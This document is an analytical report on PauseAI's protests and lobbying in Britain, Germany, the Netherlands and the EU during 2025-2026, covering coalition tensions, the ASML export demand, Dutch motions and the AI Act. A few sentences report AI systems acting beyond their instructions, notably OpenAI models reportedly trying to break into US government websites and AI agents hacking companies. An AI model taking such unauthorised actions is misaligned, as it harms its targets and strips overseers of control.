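According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Its joint march with PauseAI drew several times more people than PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind the summer before.

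*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The protester liked Fournes's speech and heard "a few references to human extinction", but objected that the other speeches had drowned them out with a general dislike of big technology companies. The assembly had a similar effect. Three of the six people at the protester's table worried mainly about extinction, yet in the summary it became the first item on a long list. Another table agreed only that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

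A second marcher complained of the opposite. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* objects to too much "doomer" rhetoric, arguing that it helps the companies by making AI seem more powerful than it is. Two marchers' opinions are weak evidence of what the other 300 thought, but they show how hard it is to write speeches for such a mixed crowd.

A critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* argues that a coalition of everyone who opposes some kind of AI work will tend to demand rules for things like image generators, which have little to do with extinction. Such rules could also strengthen the largest companies by discouraging independent researchers.

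Before the march, Miller had explained in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* how he meant to prevent this. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier AI, to keep the two brands distinct. He also thinks the group's name protects it, because it is hard to water down a demand printed on every banner. The full-time volunteer accepted much of the marcher's criticism but considered the dilution a minor problem. The volunteer argued that the march was for journalists and the general public, and that people who already fear losing power to AI companies are close to fearing that humanity will lose control to AI.

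This last argument is plausible, but nothing that happened on the day tested it. The organisers' claim of an equal partnership is also open to doubt. Miller says the two groups brought equal numbers, while another participant estimated from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If that estimate is right, PauseAI supplied fewer than a hundred of the marchers.

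By the end of the year, the two groups were marching separately. Two weeks after PauseAI UK's November rally, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* (2026) lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its reasons, but not extinction. If the November figure is right, PauseAI alone drew more people than the coalition had in February.

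### Berlin and Downing Street, September 2026

In mid-September 2026, the heads of large AI companies warned of superintelligence, and within days PauseAI demonstrated in Berlin for slower AI development. *PauseAI* (2026), an article in the Walsroder Zeitung, a regional newspaper from Lower Saxony, calls the rally one of the first of its kind in Germany. The headline is about why this worry leads so few people to protest, but the article takes the worry seriously.

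It profiles Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign and now co-leads PauseAI Deutschland. As a computer science student, he thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that other people would deal with it. ChatGPT began to change his mind, and then AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, made the danger seem close. Meindertsma had changed his mind in much the same way in Utrecht. Schmidt explains his fear with Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a pupil sets a magic broom to work and cannot stop it.

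Seven weeks later, about 90 people came to the Brandenburg Gate for speeches, music and a group display of placards. The speakers included Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, who completed a doctorate on AI in 1988 and has been writing novels about AI getting out of control for 20 years under the name Karl Olsberg. American companies' warnings may have determined the date of the September rally, but the fear he described existed in Germany long before PauseAI.

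PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street in the same week as the September rally in Berlin. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September and IBTimes UK to Wednesday the 16th, so there may have been two protests, or one of the reports has the date wrong. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined the campaign within days. Miller said that news stories about AI agents hacking companies and researchers' warnings of extinction, rather than his own protests, had suddenly made people listen.

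### What small protests achieve

A protest by just five people, with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable", led to an article in Politico and a statement from Microsoft. The timing probably mattered more than the protest, since editors already wanted stories about AI that week. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting was postponed.

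It is harder to show that the protests changed anyone's mind. The surge in supporters in September 2026 followed the news, and few of the new supporters joined protests. Even if everyone at the November rally had signed up in September, they would have made up at most one in twenty of the new supporters. Miller doesn't claim that the protests changed minds. He expects people to be persuaded mainly by progress in AI, and he sees PauseAI's job as organising those who are already worried.

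In August 2025, two months after the protest at Google DeepMind, more than 60 British politicians signed a letter from PauseAI UK complaining that the company had broken its safety commitments. It had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to test it. The institute did get early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which was the nearest thing to a concession from a company. Google may have planned this anyway, but the protesters and signatories had at least asked for something that one company could grant.

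Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops is a more encouraging precedent for PauseAI. Greenpeace and other groups protested when modified American soya began arriving in European ports in 1996, and activists later tore up test fields in Britain and France. Few of these actions needed a large crowd. By the end of 1999, the big British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand food, and EU governments had stopped approving new modified crops, a halt that lasted until 2004.

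The campaigners had several advantages that PauseAI lacks. Shoppers could refuse to buy modified food, and supermarkets could easily replace it. Many activists were willing to destroy property, which PauseAI rules out. They also began just after the British government admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, so trust in official assurances about food was low.

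Miller's most ambitious scenario relies on such a shock. An AI disaster that falls short of extinction alarms the public, PauseAI UK brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. The commenter who had questioned Miller's attendance figures put the chance of this at about 0.5%, the product of a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government gives way. These probabilities are guesses, but all three events would have to happen.

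The comparison with crops is weakest on the point PauseAI considers most important. European governments could keep modified crops out of European fields while American farmers went on planting them, but they could not keep out an American or Chinese superintelligence in the same way. Even a protest movement that won completely in Europe would still need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments.

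## Lobbying the Dutch parliament and the European Union

Lobbying suits a group as small as PauseAI because a single voter can ask to meet a member of parliament, while a protest needs a crowd. Meindertsma told Volpicelli in 2023 that he wanted to inspire people "to contact their politicians". PauseAI now offers volunteers an online tool for composing emails to politicians, a guide to writing letters and tips on persuading governments.

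PauseAI UK held a lobby day on 23 June 2026 to argue for a bill on liability, a far smaller request than a pause. It asked volunteers to email their members of parliament beforehand and arrange to meet them that day. Anyone who got no reply could still come and fill in a "green card", a slip that staff take into the chamber to request a meeting on the spot. The event page lists 12 people as going.

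In an essay on PauseAI's strategy, Matilda da Rui and Fournes argue that a social movement makes other people's work on AI governance more likely to succeed. PauseAI has its own treaty proposal, but policy organisations do much of the detailed drafting, such as the Existential Risk Observatory, which has proposed a conditional treaty.

Traces of this lobbying are hard to find in The Hague. Volunteers may well have emailed members of the Tweede Kamer, but such messages are normally private. No letter, petition or testimony from PauseAI or Meindertsma appears to have led to a motion or a parliamentary question. In Britain, politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind, but the letter only asked the company to keep promises it had already made, which is much easier to support than a halt to frontier AI.

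### The ASML demand

PauseAI's most specific request to the Dutch government concerns ASML. At the time of the Amsterdam protest in December 2025, PauseAI wanted the government to make the company supply only customers who accept three conditions:

1. The customer commits to a moratorium on superintelligence through a binding agreement.
2. The customer lets an independent regulatory commission verify that it complies.
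3. The customer demands the same of its own business customers.

The last condition would be the hardest to carry out, because ASML does not supply AI companies directly. It sells machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, which makes chips that Nvidia and others have designed. AI companies then train their models in data centres that use these chips. Each company in the chain would have to bind the next by contract, and the commission would have to check whether the AI companies kept their promises.

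Neither the moratorium nor the commission exists yet, so if the Dutch government imposed the conditions now, no chipmaker could meet them. ASML would have to stop supplying all makers of advanced chips, including chips for phones and hospital equipment. PauseAI says its plan would not affect medical research or climate modelling. That depends on inspectors being able to tell what a chip is being used for, since the same processors can run a hospital's research project or a frontier training run.

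The Dutch government can block some of ASML's sales because the company needs an export licence for its most advanced machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. But the government justifies these controls on grounds of national and international security, with military use in mind. It would have to stretch that justification a long way to refuse TSMC a machine because a customer of one of TSMC's customers might build a superintelligence, and ASML could challenge the refusal in court. The licence requirement also doesn't cover sales within the EU, where Intel already uses extreme-ultraviolet machines at its factory in Ireland.

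Even if ASML stopped all sales, the effect would be slow, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. PauseAI points out that ASML can shut its machines down remotely. This would work much faster, but it would also cut off a large part of the world's supply of advanced chips. ASML also has its own interest in AI development. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the French AI company, and became its largest shareholder.

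PauseAI's account of the protest mentions no reply from ASML or the government. The Tweede Kamer has since defended ASML's sales. In November 2026 it called on the US Congress not to pass the Match Act in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The bill would sharply restrict ASML's exports to China, which still buys the company's older machines. A week later the Kamer wrote directly to its counterparts in Washington, an unusual step, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) notes. Members could object to American restrictions and still accept Dutch ones for another purpose, but they have shown little interest in limiting ASML's market.

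### The Tweede Kamer in 2026

PauseAI's central question reached the Dutch government that year by another route, a panel of citizens called the V-100 that examines the ministries' annual reports for the Tweede Kamer. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en impact toekomstige generaties* (2026) responds to the panel's questions on AI, including what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans and where it would draw the line for stopping or further regulating development.

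Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, answered on 16 June in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Aerdts, 2026). She wrote that the AI Act contains no limit beyond which AI development is forbidden. The cabinet would follow developments closely and adjust its policy to their effects rather than plan for one particular scenario. It would also try to make the Netherlands a leader in responsible AI innovation. This approach is sensible for effects that appear gradually, such as changes in the labour market, but it offers no protection against the human extinction PauseAI warns about, because nobody would be left to adjust the policy.

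On the same day, two members of the Tweede Kamer asked the government to take the lead with European partners in improving the conditions for developing frontier AI models, including computing power, research and talent (Klos and Dassen, 2026, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*). They argued that access to AI must not depend on one-sided decisions by other countries. Four days earlier, the American government had barred Anthropic from offering two of its strongest models outside the United States.

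Laurens Dassen leads Volt, a pan-European party that won one of the Kamer's 150 seats in 2025. Of all Dutch politicians' proposals, his come closest to PauseAI's. In a policy paper he sent to the Kamer on 25 June (Dassen, 2026, *Geleidende brief*), he wrote that politicians must regulate AI and even hold back its development when policy cannot keep up. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* calls for the Netherlands to start a coalition of middle-sized countries, which would then try to bring in the United States and China. Ideally this would lead to a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with international supervision and a ban on further development of the most dangerous systems.

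In the paper, Dassen also proposes that the government and ASML research ways of checking what AI chips are used for, rather than that ASML refuse customers. Registers would record where the chips are and who controls them, while sensors in data centres or security features in the chips would reveal large undeclared training runs. These measures would give a commission the means to verify compliance, which PauseAI assumes in its demand.

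The paper also calls for European computing power and public investment in a European AI industry. Dassen argues that models used to defend against cyberattacks must be at least as powerful as those used to attack. This is a reason to keep up in the AI race, which conflicts with a pause. If a European company caught up with OpenAI, a pause would have to stop another developer, and that company's government would have more to lose by stopping it. Europe could pursue both aims only if it built its computing capacity for models below an agreed limit, but Klos and Dassen's motion was explicitly about frontier models.

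On 30 June, Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, also asked the government to press for an emergency European Council summit that summer to discuss and act on AI's effects on the economy and society. The cabinet had said it saw no need for one. Two days later, Dassen (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, replaced this with a request that the government urge António Costa, the Council's president, to hold an extra summit solely on AI. He added security to the agenda and dropped the summer deadline and the call for action. Neither version mentions extinction or a pause.

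The printed texts of the three motions don't record votes, so they are evidence of what their sponsors wanted but not of whether a majority agreed. There is no documented sign that PauseAI influenced them. Dassen doesn't mention the group when he discusses ASML and the treaty, and he cites The Future Society, a policy organisation, for his ideas on insurance and criminal liability.

His paper indicates how little attention the subject had received. He counted 40 motions up to mid-May 2026 that were mainly about AI's opportunities, seven of which asked for looser rules. Another 29 expressed some concern, but only eight of those asked for regulation. Members submitted 916 motions on asylum over the same period.

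The risk of human extinction from AI came up in the Dutch parliament in September. On the 10th, Chris Stoffer of the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party, sent the government written questions. *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie* (Stoffer, 2026) cited two news reports about warnings from researchers at leading AI companies, one of them under a headline about the possibility that AI would exterminate humanity. The following week, Dassen raised the future of AI in the main annual debate with the cabinet, where others dismissed his concerns. He repeated them on television after news that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites without being instructed to, as EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reports.

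In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals asked five members of the government whether Dutch security law could deal with a threat that comes from an AI system's own behaviour and not from a hostile person or state. In December 2024, the Dutch intelligence services and the counterterrorism coordinator had called the chance of autonomous AI affecting national security by gaining control over people "very small". Nicolaï asked whether the incidents of 2026 had changed their minds.

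A Protestant party, a pro-European party and an animal-rights party, which have little else in common, now shared the worry. But Stoffer and Nicolaï had both been reading about American companies. The concern had reached the Dutch parliament largely from American laboratories through the Dutch press, and the Utrecht campaign had played no visible part.

### From a postponed meeting to the European Parliament

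PauseAI's lobbying in Brussels is better documented. Meindertsma's postponed meeting of May 2023 was to have been with an official on a European commissioner's private staff. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had also called for an international meeting on AI.

Almost three years later, on Monday 23 February 2026, PauseAI spoke inside the European Parliament, where Stuart Russell and Maxime Fournes addressed members. PauseAI had planned a volunteers' conference in Brussels for 11 to 13 December 2025, but moved it to February so that Russell could attend and join a panel with European lawmakers, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

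PauseAI's own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, does not name the hosts or give the number of attendees. It quotes four of the Parliament's 720 members. Ondřej Kolář from Czechia warned that "something terrible might happen" unless politicians regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, saw political momentum building "towards a moratorium on AI development" and wanted to work out a framework with the companies' chief executives. Victor Negrescu of Romania, a vice-president of the Parliament, thought Europe could still influence how the world governs AI.

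The fourth was Brando Benifei, who now called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." He had already accepted in 2023 that such risks exist, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

Russell told the members that eight out of ten top AI researchers were convinced that human-level AI would lead to a loss of control. The AI Impacts surveys do not support a figure anywhere near that high.

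After the meeting, about 100 people demonstrated outside. PauseAI wanted the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty that would pause frontier AI "beyond the current state of the art" until safety research had made demonstrable progress. It also wanted international monitoring of computing power and compulsory safety evaluations.

The Commission has to recommend such negotiations, and the Council, where the national governments sit, has to authorise them. Members of the Parliament cannot open them, and the Parliament decides whether to consent only at the end. Sympathetic members can press the Commission and the Council, but in PauseAI's account, none of the four promised to table a resolution. In November PauseAI Deutschland was still asking Germany to get negotiations started.

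Others in the European Parliament also support a treaty. In April 2026 Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, who was drafting a report on AI for its constitutional committee, called for an international framework comparable to earlier treaties on destabilising technologies, according to *Verslag van drie interparlementaire bijeenkomsten over AI (AI-Days)* (2026), a report by a delegation from both houses of the Dutch Staten-Generaal. His main concern was democratic control. In the same discussion his colleague Gheorghe Piperea warned against overregulation.

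In August, the campaign group WeMove Europe started a petition for almost exactly what PauseAI wants. The petition, *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026), calls on the EU to lead a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent inspectors that their systems are safe. It cites a series of incidents in which AI systems acted on their own, and warnings from the programmers who build them.

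### How far the AI Act is from a pause

The AI Act and PauseAI's plan both use a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Under the Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise.

| Stage | AI Act | PauseAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer tells the Commission that the model will pass the limit, but needs no permission | An international agency must approve the training, and may do so only if safety can be guaranteed |
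| Before release | The developer tests the model and reduces the risks it finds | Independent testers must find no dangerous capabilities |
| After release | The developer reports serious incidents; the Commission can demand that it withdraw the model from the EU market | The developer is liable for crimes people commit with the model |

These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. Its power to have a model withdrawn is the closest the Act comes to stopping AI development. But that power covers only models on the European market, so a company can still train a model in Texas and use it internally.

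Fournes told the Parliament that the Act was not designed to deal with existential risk from superintelligence. That is fair, but the code of practice that spells out the Act's duties names loss of control as one of the risks developers must assess. Dassen complains that the drafters removed a requirement for explicit go or no-go decisions on deploying risky models. That requirement would have brought the rules closer to what PauseAI wants.

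Politicians have recently been loosening the Act. Dassen reports that in May 2026 the EU postponed rules for high-risk uses by a year. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the changes, objected that the Commission was amending the law before it was fully in force and without a formal impact assessment. In the Tweede Kamer, *Motie van het lid Valize* (Valize, 2025) had cited dozens of European technology companies and other parties calling for a two-year pause of the Act.

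### Does European pressure count?

Even a strict European law would not affect most frontier AI, because companies build it mainly in the United States and China. Shortly before the Brussels event, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes replied that American governments change and that a framework must be ready when they do.

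He gave two precedents, the Paris climate agreement and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR changed how American companies handle data because they wanted to keep their European customers. Aerdts makes a similar point about the AI Act, which covers every system sold in the EU, wherever it was developed. But a pause would deprive those companies of their next generation of products, whereas complying with the GDPR took only some money and effort. They might prefer to lose the European market. The American export ban of June 2026 also weakens the threat of closing that market, because it shows that the US government will sometimes give up those sales itself.

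The climate comparison has a different problem. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if others do nothing, but if every country except the United States paused frontier AI, American companies could still build the system that PauseAI fears. Under Barack Obama, the United States also helped negotiate the Paris agreement, so Fournes is only partly right that it was built "despite years of American resistance".

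ASML is the better argument, because its machines affect what companies can train in America as well as what they can sell in Europe. Fournes told the Parliament that Europe already has this leverage through ASML's machines and the optics inside them, which the German company Zeiss makes. But ASML also depends on America, because it makes the light sources for its extreme-ultraviolet machines in San Diego. The American government could retaliate by cutting off the supply.

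That leaves Dassen's coalition of middle-sized countries. He thinks they are a good place to start because they are not in the AI race, although his own motion with Klos would bring them into it. A few of them together could do much more than the Netherlands alone. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea most of the memory used with them, and Japan many of the materials. If these countries joined the Dutch and the Germans, American companies could not quickly replace them as suppliers. But all of them rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan in particular seems very unlikely to cut off American companies against the US government's wishes.
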